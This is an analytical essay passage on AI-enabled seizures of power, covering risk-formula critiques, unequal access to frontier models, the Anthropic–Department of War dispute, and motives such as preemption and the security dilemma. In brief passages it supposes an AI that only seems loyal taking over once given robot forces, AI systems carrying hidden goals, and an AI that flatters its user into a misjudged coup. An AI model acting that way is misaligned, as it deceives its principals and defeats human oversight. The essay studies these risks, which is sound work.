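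*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox 2008) first criticizes the formula for ignoring correlations among its parts. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox 2011) adds that such correlations can reverse a ranking. In an invented example, one commander has troops near the capital half the time and a political crisis to exploit half the time, and the two always coincide because the government calls in the troops whenever there is a crisis. A second commander has troops available 60% of the time and a crisis 60% of the time, but crises tend to send the troops to the border, so the two coincide only 20% of the time. Multiplying the separate figures gives 25% for the first commander and 36% for the second, but the first has both troops and a crisis 50% of the time, compared with 20% for the second.

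Cox also objects that the numbers are subjective and ambiguous, that scores can't be used to work out how best to divide a budget, and that risks can't properly be added together. For example, if an analyst scores a company's chief executive, head of security and chief scientist separately as possible usurpers, the sum may count a single plot three times.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) is less critical. It accepts threat, vulnerability and consequence as a suitable way to break down risk, but finds that simply multiplying them is inadequate for calculating terrorism risk. The committee did not object to using the formula for floods, which engineers have done since the nineteenth century and can check against long records. For terrorism, it says, analysts can still multiply probabilities that account for how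 the factors depend on each other. It is harder to capture feedback, where a choice that changes one factor also changes the others.

The council's distinction also applies to means, motive and opportunity, because the headings are still useful even if nobody multiplies the scores. *Danger Zone*, the Combating Terrorism Center's review of more than 60 works on terrorism risk, found that the field still defines risk as a function of the same three parts.

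An analyst who distrusts motive scores could give motive less weight. The council reports that FEMA did this with threat in some grant programmes, cutting its weight from 0.20 to 0.10 so that the results would depend less on guesses about who might attack. With a weight of 0.1 on motive and 0.45 each on means and opportunity, P's average rises to 0.82 while Q and R stay at about 0.50. But this would mostly rank offices by how much power they hold, and readers could easily mistake it for a ranking of who is likely to seize more.

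### Actors who respond to the ranking

Unlike floods, attackers can respond to predictions about them. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine an attacker who knows how the defender has ranked five possible attacks. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender will be ready for them, rejects the bottom two as hopeless, and chooses the middle one, so the ranking makes itself wrong. Another attacker, with no idea what would work, tries whatever the defender rates as most likely to succeed, so the ranking comes true whichever attack is at the top.

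The effect is probably weaker for people than for methods of attack, since a general can't become the head of an AI company just because the company has fewer guards. But ranking someone low can still give them an opening if courts, journalists and legislators stop watching them. Allies of a highly ranked actor may also act through someone nobody has scored.

Brown and Cox give a second example to show why defending against the most likely attack can be a mistake. An attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000. Plan B looks more likely, so a defender who considers only the most likely attack would defend against B alone.

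But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. If it would, which has a 60% chance, the attacker uses it. Otherwise the attacker switches to A, which succeeds 30% of the time. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, and defending against both saves 576,000. For the same reason, it may be better to spread safeguards over companies, governments and armies than to concentrate them on whichever ranks highest.

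Barry Ezell, who had defended the formula with several colleagues, replied that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. That is hard to dispute, but it is a problem for every forecast of a secretive opponent, not only for those that multiply. Cox prefers a model in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence. Predicting the response requires some idea of what the attacker wants, so the defender still has to judge motive.

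### Do the factors make up for one another over time?

Some of the disagreement over whether to multiply the factors or average them may come from mixing up two timescales. On a particular day, an ambitious person without soldiers, money or machines can't seize a state, so the factors multiply. Over ten years, the same person can acquire means by raising money, recruiting followers, winning office or building a company, so on this view one factor can make up for another.

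This view applies to actors like R. If R's ambition adds 0.05 a year to R's means and nothing else changes, R's product doubles in four years, from 0.126 to 0.252. An analyst who used only today's scores would miss this increase. But while an actor can buy computing power within months, legal authority over an army usually requires an election, an appointment or a coup. Other people may also notice the preparations and remove the opportunity, which is the kind of feedback the National Research Council says a product can't represent.

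Patience improves an attacker's odds without adding any means. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who acts only when the chance of success reaches some threshold. A more patient attacker sets a higher threshold, waits longer and is more likely to succeed when they act. So nobody can estimate the chance of success given an attempt without knowing how patient the attacker is.

As a simple model of the effect, suppose that the plotter's chance of success each month is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, regardless of earlier months. A plotter who acts in the first month succeeds half the time. One who holds out for a chance of at least 90% waits ten months on average and succeeds 95% of the time.

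Suppose each month of waiting brings a 5% chance of losing the post, being found out or having a rival catch up. The plotter who holds out for 90% then succeeds only 66% of the time, while one who settles for 70% succeeds 76% of the time. Waiting is worth less when an advantage is short-lived, and a lead in AI might last only months.

Even if the current holder of an office has no motive to take over, a later one might. P may never want to rule, but P will retire and a successor will inherit the forces and the opportunity. If each holder of P's office has a one in ten chance of wanting to take over, the chance that at least one of the next five does is 41%. The average, which put P first, is a poor guide to what P will do this year but a better one to what P's office might make possible over a generation. A ranking for the next election should multiply the factors, using estimates that account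 for how they are linked. A ranking for the next thirty years should score R's ambition by what R might acquire, and P's office by who might come to hold it.

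## Is access to frontier AI enough to take power?

An actor's score for means depends partly on which AI systems the actor can use. Employees of the company that builds a frontier model use it first, often followed by selected customers and government agencies. The public gets access last, sometimes to a version that refuses some requests.

### Who can use the strongest systems

Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, staggered access in this way in 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model that is particularly good at finding flaws in software. Judge Rita Lin describes the sequence in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), her ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model. On 7 April it announced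 Project Glasswing, which offered Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work, and it later gave government partners access. Lin cites news reports from around 17 April that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

OpenAI did something similar with GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities. The skill that lets a defender find and repair a flaw also lets an attacker exploit it. A staggered release gives defenders time to make repairs first, but it also gives a few people an advantage over everyone else.

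Governments can get different terms as well as earlier access. Claude Gov, a set of models for national security agencies, came with a usage policy that allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can intervene when a user makes a harmful request, and in 2025 it refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Two users of nominally the same model may therefore have quite different means.

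Open-weight models limit how long an advantage lasts. Their developers publish the numerical parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models and try to train away their refusals. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that open-weight models caught up with the best closed ones after about three months on average. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi reported that its strongest open-weight model scored 46 on Artificial Analysis's index of general capability, when the leading closed model scored 58. The lag in one skill, such as breaking into computers, can be longer than an average of this kind suggests. A small group that downloads an open model also can't run nearly as many copies as the company with the largest data centres.

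### Access inside a company

Forethought argues that there is a serious risk of someone using AI to take power even if several companies have equally good models and might be expected to check one another. It argues that the risk is much higher if one project is alone at the frontier. A chief executive or a government official could demand exclusive access to the newest capabilities and justify the demand by citing security or productivity.

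It isn't enough to know that all employees can use a model, because some may control far more copies than others. Suppose a company can run a million copies of its best system, and each of its 5,000 employees may use 20, or 100,000 in total. Whoever allocates the remaining computing power can use the other 900,000, nine times as many as everyone else in the company combined.

That person may also be able to use a version not yet trained to refuse harmful requests, and to hide what the copies are doing from colleagues. A rival company with an equally good model would have no direct way to find out. So an analyst needs to know who can run which version, on how much hardware and with whose knowledge. Internal checks on executives, such as boards and security teams, matter as much as competition.

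### What an actor needs besides AI

In 1986 the economist David Teece asked why companies that invent something often earn less from it than companies that copy it. One of his examples in *Profiting from Technological Innovation* is EMI, the British company that developed the CT scanner. Within a decade, rivals with better sales, training and servicing had taken the market, and EMI had left the business. Teece used the term "complementary assets" for the things a company needs besides the invention to make money from it. He argued that if competitors can easily copy an invention, the profits tend to go to whoever owns the complementary assets.

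The same idea applies to turning AI capability into control over other people. The table lists the main complementary assets for taking power.

| Asset | Who mostly controls it now | How far money can buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Armed force | States | Guards and contractors, but not command of an army |
| Legal authority | Elected leaders, legislatures, courts, ruling parties | Influence over officeholders, but not lawfully the office |
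| Legitimacy, or people's belief that someone has the right to rule | Whoever the public and officials accept | Publicity, which people may not believe |
| Administration | Civil servants and managers | Staff and software, but not quickly the habit of obedience |
| Money | States, investors, large companies | Not applicable |
| Chips and energy | A few manufacturers, cloud companies, utilities | Most of it, if suppliers and regulators agree |

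Leading AI companies are strong in the last two rows and weak in the first four. A head of state is usually the other way round, though governments can also raise a lot of money.

Teece also separated generic assets, which many products can use, from specialised ones, which someone has to adapt to a particular product. If an army builds its planning tools around one AI model and the supplier adapts that model for the army, each comes to depend on the other. The side that can replace the other more easily has the stronger position. An AI company whose rivals match its models within months is easy to replace.

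Teece was writing about companies that obey the law. If they lack a factory, they build one or sign a contract with someone who has one. Someone trying to seize power might steal an asset instead, for example by hacking into an army's weapons. Teece's argument therefore shows what such a person lacks, but not that they can't get it.

### When one kind of power buys another

The sociologist Michael Mann distinguished four sources of power in *The Sources of Social Power* (first volume 1986). Ideological power comes from shaping what people believe and value, economic power from controlling production and exchange, military power from organised violence, and political power from the central regulation of a territory, which today mostly means the state. Mann did not think any one of them always determines the others.

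An actor with a lot of one kind of power can often use it to gain another. Soldiers who take the capital gain political power, and a government can use its political power to make a company richer or poorer. But this can fail, because it depends on other people cooperating. During Kapp's failed coup in Berlin, the central bank refused to give him money, so he had soldiers in the streets but couldn't pay for a government.

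Some business leaders have recently gained some influence over American military planning. IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* reports that Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, set up an advisory project called Project Meridian in September 2026 to recommend new military technologies. Its co-leaders include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. Three watchdog groups have sued the Pentagon, but not Musk, alleging that the project breaks a law on open meetings and balanced membership. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the project, said that participants would gain no advantage in government purchasing.

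The project's leaders can advise the Pentagon, but they can't give orders to its soldiers. Someone who wanted to use money to gain command of an army would still need officials to sign the contracts and officers to obey. An actor must win the cooperation of people such as tax collectors, bank staff, power station engineers and Singh's uncommitted commanders.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

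Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, is one of the most direct examples of what a state can do to a company that holds a frontier model. Most of the facts up to August 2026 come from Lin's ruling, which lists them as undisputed.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. But these were only contractual promises, because Anthropic could not see what the Department asked Claude to do, and could not alter the model or shut it down once the Department had it.

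In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law didn't anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Department, later said that the company wanted a role in approving military operations, and that its leaders had expected the Department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage terms.

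Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Department's partners, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial supplies for national defence, to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the Department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

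The next day President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Department and others six months to phase it out. He accused the company of trying to dictate how the military fights, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it didn't help with the transition. Hegseth then accused Anthropic of seeking veto power over military operations, and announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Some agencies cut off Claude that day. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing that "we are very close here".

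The Department had relied on two procurement laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, that the government had denied the company due process, and that Hegseth had misused a law about sabotage by an "adversary". She rejected a claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers, and wrote that the Department was free to choose another supplier.

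The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, sided with the government. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case went on because it didn't want judges to manage military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one.

The law in the Washington case covers risks from "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains, so the majority didn't need to find that Anthropic was hostile. The majority also concluded that the Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public views. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA*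 (2026), she thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

The two courts drew different conclusions from some of the same events. Steptoe's lawyers write that the majority counted Claude's refusals to answer an agency's researchers as evidence that it might fail during an operation. Lin had noted that the agency was using the commercial model, that Anthropic worked promptly to resolve the problem, and that nothing suggested malice.

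The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* supports the government, arguing that officials accountable to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war, and that a supplier who can withhold or alter a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Anthropic petitioned the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors.

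On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse a rehearing, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The court had not announced a decision by late November.

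A Department spokesperson has said that the Department no longer uses Anthropic's products, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

### What the government could and couldn't do

The government was able to shut a leading AI company out of sales to the world's largest military customer and frighten its other customers. More than a hundred businesses told Anthropic they were worried about working with it. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Lin's injunction kept the broadest measures from taking full effect, so nobody knows whether that estimate was right. Anthropic still raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, according to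 the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's report *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

But the government didn't get the version of Claude it had asked for, one without the two restrictions. Hegseth never carried out his threat to compel the company. Officials still wanted Anthropic's technology. Freedom Bunker cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, and civilian officials were discussing Mythos with Amodei within weeks of Trump's order.

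Anthropic's bargaining position was weak, as Teece's argument predicts. Hegseth could do without Claude because other companies sold similar models. He told Amodei so, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. A company with a model far ahead of the rest would have had more leverage, but the government would also have had a stronger reason to use the law to take the model, so the company might not have stayed independent.

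The dispute is still a narrow test of whether a company could take power. Anthropic refused to sell a service on certain terms and offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The government did not try to seize the model or its data centres, so the dispute offers little evidence about what would happen if a company resisted physically or a government ignored the courts.

### Could AI supply what is missing?

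Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI could supply the other assets needed to take power. It expects that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system that matches human experts, if each copy were as efficient as a human brain. Those copies could earn trillions of dollars, design weapons without human engineers who might alert the authorities, and look for legal weaknesses in a constitution. Robots could provide labour and force. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run and might cost less than $1 an hour if more were produced, but it says robots still need significant technical progress to match humans at every task.

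If this is right, access to frontier AI could eventually be enough to take power. The other assets in the table would matter mainly at the start, when the actor still needs suppliers and hasn't built a force.

The start may be the hardest part, however. A data centre needs electricity and replacement parts, and police the company doesn't control could enter the building. A company leader would have to build or capture an armed force before the state noticed and cut off the power, so secrecy and speed would matter as much as the AI's intelligence. A head of state would have less to do, because the police and the army already answer to that office and AI would only have to make them more obedient.

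Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagree with the premise. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* they compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they expect its economic and social effects to take decades. They distinguish inventing a method from making useful products and from diffusion, the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Diffusion is slow because organisations have to change their rules, train their staff and learn from mistakes, and it is slowest where errors could kill people. Electric motors did little for factories until owners rebuilt the plants around them, which took about forty years.

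Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, by which they mean the ability to change the world. They argue that a very capable system gains power only if people connect it to something and let it act, and that people can decide how much to allow. They worry about concentration too, but they think restricting access contributes to it, because limiting strong models to a few groups creates single points of failure. They would rather make society more resilient to misuse. Forethought also wants several independent groups to have access to strong models, so the two sides disagree more about how fast the danger could arrive than about that remedy.

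The Anthropic dispute partly supports both views. The Department took 18 months to vet the company, and civilian agencies could drop Claude in hours, perhaps because they had not yet built much around it. This fits slow diffusion. But the Department was using Claude in military operations within about two years of first adopting it, and agencies were reportedly deploying Mythos about ten days after Anthropic announced it.

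### Evidence that would separate the two views

Useful evidence on this disagreement would show whether leaders are starting to need fewer people. Higher benchmark scores wouldn't settle it, since both sides expect models to improve. Slow adoption today wouldn't either, because Forethought's argument is about systems far beyond those of 2025.

One measure is the number of people who must agree before an order takes effect. If an air force's drone strikes once needed approval from a pilot, a commander and a lawyer, and now need only the commander's, AI has replaced two people who could have refused. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this number to fall slowly in dangerous work, but Forethought expects competition between states to push armies to automate faster than they can build safeguards.

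The time it takes to replace a supplier would also help answer this question. The Department gave itself 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and has since reported that it no longer uses them. If an army ever can't replace its main AI supplier without losing the ability to fight, that supplier will have turned its economic power into something close to military power. Weapons production is a harder test for Forethought's position, because an AI company would have to turn designs into working machines without the usual arms manufacturers.

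Cybersecurity will probably provide the first clear evidence, through how long intruders with the strongest models can hold the systems they break into. Attackers need few assets besides the AI and an internet connection, so capability should turn into control of computer systems sooner than it does for armies or tax offices. Even a large lead in capability gives only brief control if defenders usually recover their systems within days. But intruders who can lock the owners out for months could use those systems to get money or weapons that their AI doesn't supply.

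## Why would someone with advanced AI want to take power?

Even an actor with frontier AI and every other asset needs a reason to take power. People have long taken power because they enjoy it, want to serve a cause, or fear what would happen to them without it. People who don't think of themselves as power-seekers may also do so because they believe that somebody worse is about to take power, that they are only protecting themselves, or that they would rule well.

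### Ambition, ideology and fear of punishment

Ambition is probably the most common motive. In the interview with Filan, Davidson compared AI-enabled coups with terrorists' use of AI to make biological weapons. Few people want everyone to die, he said, but there are "very many people who want more power", and many of them will have a lot of control over AI. Most ambitious people stay within the law, though an unexpected opportunity can tempt some of them to break it. They can also wait if the odds are poor, because they already enjoy the power they have.

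Someone with an ideology wants power to impose a particular order on society. The Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote for Russia's Constituent Assembly in late 1917. They closed the assembly after a single sitting, and Lenin argued that workers' councils were a higher form of democracy. Believers may take risks that a merely ambitious person would refuse, because they count the cause's success as a gain even if they don't live to see it. But Davidson told Filan that people seeking power have often persuaded others of an ideology that served their purposes, and he thinks AI might be very good at this.

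A leader who expects prison, exile or death after losing office has a reason to hold on to it. According to the Roman biographer Suetonius, Julius Caesar's enemies threatened to put him on trial once he gave up his command. After his decisive victory in the civil war, Caesar said that they would have condemned him if he hadn't turned to his army. Historians disagree about how likely a trial was.

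This fear tends to grow, because each illegal step a leader takes to stay in office adds to what a successor could punish. An offer of safe retirement removes the motive only if the leader trusts it. Augusto Pinochet, who led Chile's 1973 coup, gave up command of the army in March 1998 and became a senator for life, with immunity from prosecution at home. British police arrested him in London that October on a Spanish warrant.

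### Taking power before somebody worse does

Preemption means taking power to stop someone worse from taking it first. A leader who reasons this way may sincerely prefer a world where nobody rules alone.

Suppose a leader values a future with dispersed power at 100, one under their own rule at 80 and one under a rival's rule at 0. The leader thinks that their own attempt would succeed 60% of the time, and values failure at 0. Acting is then worth 0.6 × 80 = 48. If q is the chance that the rival takes over while the leader waits, waiting is worth 100 × (1 − q). Acting looks better when

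48 > 100 × (1 − q), or q > 52%

If the leader values their own rule at 100, the same as dispersed power, acting is worth 60 and the threshold falls to 40%.

The result depends heavily on what would happen if the attempt failed. If failure put the leader in prison but left power dispersed, a selfless leader might value it at 60. Acting would then be worth 72, and the threshold would be only 28%. But a failed coup may also help the rival tighten control, and then 0 would be a more accurate value.

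The example also leaves out the leader's options besides waiting or taking power, such as warning the legislature, publishing what they know about the rival, or proposing that outsiders inspect both sides. Suppose the rival has a 60% chance of taking over, and such steps would cut it to 40%. Taking them is then worth 60, compared with 48 for a coup. In the first version of the example, any lawful measure that brings the rival's chance below 52% is better than a coup, if the measure itself has little downside. Someone who claims to have had no choice therefore needs to explain what else they tried.

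### How two leaders frighten each other

Two leaders can push each other into trying to take power even if neither wants to rule. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma, a term John Herz introduced in 1950. The steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbours feel less safe, so they take precautions of their own.

Suppose the head of an AI company and a head of state each think there is a 25% chance that the other will take over. The company restricts its newest model to a few employees to stop foreign spies from stealing it, but the head of state sees this as a bid for exclusive access. The government then posts soldiers at the company's data centres to protect them from sabotage, and the company's head thinks the government is preparing to seize them.

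If each round of precautions adds ten percentage points to both estimates, they reach 45% after two rounds and 55% after three. Leaders who value their own rule at 100 cross their threshold in the second round, and those who value it at 80 do so in the third, even though neither side has learned anything about what the other wants.

Each leader also has to consider what the other is afraid of. Suppose that whoever moves first succeeds 60% of the time. If the leader who values their own rule at 80 is certain that the rival will try to take power, q is 60%, so this leader reaches the 52% threshold when about 87% sure that the rival will try. Like Singh's uncommitted commanders, the leaders act on what they expect others to do. They both wait, and each gets 100, if they trust each other, but both want to move first if each expects the other to try.

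The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and nobody can tell whether a rival is preparing to attack or to defend. Frontier AI may meet both conditions, because its cyber skills help both attackers and defenders, and a leader who thinks a few months' head start could be decisive has little time to check a rival's intentions.

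Warnings about concentrated power can also make the problem worse. 80,000 Hours worries about a "scramble for power", in which people who think everyone else is consolidating power try to seize it first. A published ranking of who is likely to seize power could set off such a scramble, because everyone on the list can read the entries about the others.

### The fear of an "AGI dictatorship" at OpenAI

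The founders of OpenAI expressed such fears in private. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016* quotes an email from Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, saying that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

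In 2017 OpenAI's founders discussed creating a for-profit company to pay for computing power, and had to decide who would control it. Their emails came out during a lawsuit Musk later brought, and OpenAI (2024) published many of them. On 13 September Musk proposed terms under which he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but added that this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to 12 to 16 people and his own influence to be about a quarter, and wrote that he should probably lose if all the other directors opposed him.

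A week later Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match or beat people at most tasks). They noted that Musk had said he didn't want to control the final AGI, but thought the negotiation had shown that absolute control was extremely important to him. They feared he would keep it as the company got closer to AGI.

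Sutskever and Brockman also reminded Musk of his worry that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, "could create an AGI dictatorship", and said they shared it. They concluded that it would be a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. The quoted phrase is their description of Musk's concern, though Tom's Hardware credits it to Musk.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying. The two also told Altman they didn't understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Altman told the group he remained enthusiastic about the non-profit structure. The struggle ended with Altman as chief executive, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal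 turmoil*.

Musk and his partners built a rival laboratory partly because Musk feared Hassabis, and two of those partners then feared that it would put Musk in the position he feared Hassabis would hold. The emails are poor evidence about Hassabis, since they all come from his competitors. They also show people choosing alternatives to preemption. Sutskever and Brockman held out for a different structure, and in January 2018 Brockman urged his colleagues to adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, meaning that they should not risk destroying the world to win a close race.

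OpenAI's founders still disagree about what each of them wanted. *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which OpenAI wrote as the defendant in Musk's lawsuit, claims that Musk said he needed full control because he had suffered from lacking it before, and that he wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars. Musk accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by "stealing a charity". CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that in May 2026 a jury found he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims. Musk replied that the court had never ruled on the merits and that he would appeal.

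### Reaching powerful AI first

People make the same argument about countries. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that whoever first develops sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming military and economic superiority. It cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of only months could be decisive.

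Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the AI race and then offer China a deal. The United States would share the technology's peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in return for limits on the technology's spread. Amodei has argued that American companies need better models than Chinese companies have if democracies are to prevail. He hopes democracies could turn such a lead into a lasting advantage, an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

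Neither of them argues for one-person rule, and a coalition of democracies would still have voters, courts and parliaments. But Amadori and colleagues say it isn't clear that the country that wins such a race would stay stable internally. Someone inside the country could use its lead to take power.

Fear of a foreign rival can also change who controls a project at home. In July 2017 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever an article about China's AI plans and wrote that China would do whatever it took to get what OpenAI developed. He thought this might be another reason to change course. Brockman agreed and outlined a path from a non-profit to a for-profit company and eventually a government project.

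Some writers want the first developer to take one decisive step to protect everyone else. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, calls this a "pivotal act". His 2022 example was an AI that destroys the world's advanced AI chips, though he said this wasn't the act he would recommend. Amadori and colleagues describe a version in which the leading power uses threats or military action to stop all other AI programmes, which would make its dominance permanent.

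The AI researcher Andrew Critch objected in 2022 that planning a pivotal act makes other people distrust the planner and race against them. In the threshold example, a developer that announced such a plan would raise every rival's estimate of q.

### Would a well-meaning ruler rule well?

People who make the case for their own benevolent rule are the judges of their own claims that they would use power well or need it to prevent a catastrophe. A president, a general and the head of an AI company could each argue that the other two can't be trusted, and if each believes they would be the best ruler of the three, at least two are wrong. In the example, a leader who raises the value they assign to their own rule from 80 to 100 lowers the threshold by 12 points without learning anything new about the rival.

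In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) argues that people willing to seize power are likely to be worse than average. He expects more of them to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, manipulativeness and a lack of empathy). To illustrate how strong this effect could be, suppose 10% of leaders are callous, and that half of the callous leaders would seize power if given the chance, compared with 5% of the others. More than half of those who seized power would then be callous.

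Davidson thinks whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for the law and for other people's freedom than on their long-term goals. Anyone who judges actions only by their results has a reason to want control. A safeguard that screens people for kind goals could therefore miss a well-meaning person who sees nothing wrong with a coup.

Davidson also suggests, in a note he calls rough, that a ruler who already had everything would have less reason to treat others badly, since people often do so to gain something. 80,000 Hours doesn't find similar arguments very convincing. It says that a ruler who could never lose power would no longer have a rational motive to silence critics, and that someone might even take power reluctantly, as the lesser evil. But such a ruler could still act out of spite or fanaticism, and would face no consequences for dropping good intentions when they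 became inconvenient.

Leaders may also misjudge their chances. Suppose the leader in the first example believes an attempt would succeed 60% of the time, but the true figure is 40%. If the rival's chance is 55%, the leader acts because an attempt seems to be worth 48 and holding back is worth 45. The attempt is really worth only 32. Subordinates who want to please the leader make this error more likely, and so would an AI system that flatters its user.

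The problem gets worse as the number of capable actors grows, because any one of them can act alone. If six leaders each have a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that they must take power, the chance that at least one does is 47%, assuming their errors are independent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. They suggest that people in this position should take into account that others with similar information have chosen not to act.

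### Would concentrated power make AI safer?

The best case for concentrating power is that it could lower other risks. 80,000 Hours, which is mainly worried about concentration, lists three ways. A sole developer would have no competitors pushing it to neglect safety, so AI systems might be less likely to escape human control. If one country held all the power, there could be no war between great powers. And if only one actor had dangerous capabilities, fewer people could use them to make biological weapons.

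This can change the threshold a lot. Suppose a leader believes that dispersed power carries a 30% chance of an AI catastrophe, worth 0, and that their own rule would prevent it. Dispersed power is then worth 70 to them, less than the 80 they assign to their own rule, and the threshold falls from 52% to about 31%. To such a leader, even a fairly small danger from a rival could justify a coup.

But the leader would need to trust AI systems to take power. Davidson told Filan that a president who gives an army of robots to an AI that only seems loyal is preparing the way for the AI itself to take over. If the leader's own rule also carries a 30% chance of catastrophe, it is worth 56 instead of 80. Acting is then worth about 34, and the threshold returns to 52%. The argument therefore holds only if one person's rule makes AI safer than other arrangements would, but a leader who has to hide a plot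 from colleagues can't easily ask them to check the AI.

80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international agreements and technical research could reduce the same risks without a single ruler. It also distinguishes a world in which power is already concentrated from the process of getting there. During that process, rivals who expect to lose everything may take bigger gambles, and Aschenbrenner himself mentions the danger of last-ditch military attempts to sabotage the leader. Some measures help with both problems, such as audits for hidden goals in AI systems, which can find goals planted by a person as well as goals that arose by accident. 80,000 Hours thinks it isn't clear whether concentrating power would raise or lower the other risks overall.

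Much of the safety benefit would come from having fewer competing projects, and a country can merge its projects without giving one person control of the result. In his 80,000 Hours podcast interview, Davidson accepts that there are reasonable national security grounds for a single project, since it could be easier to protect from foreign spies. He also acknowledges that some people favour one because it would end racing between companies. But he warns that once AI systems do the research, such a project could end up obeying one person at the top. He would have people oversee the AI systems on each team, limit each person's access to other teams' work, and publish the project's risk analyses, including those of insider threats.

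## Can ambition for power be inferred from words and conduct?

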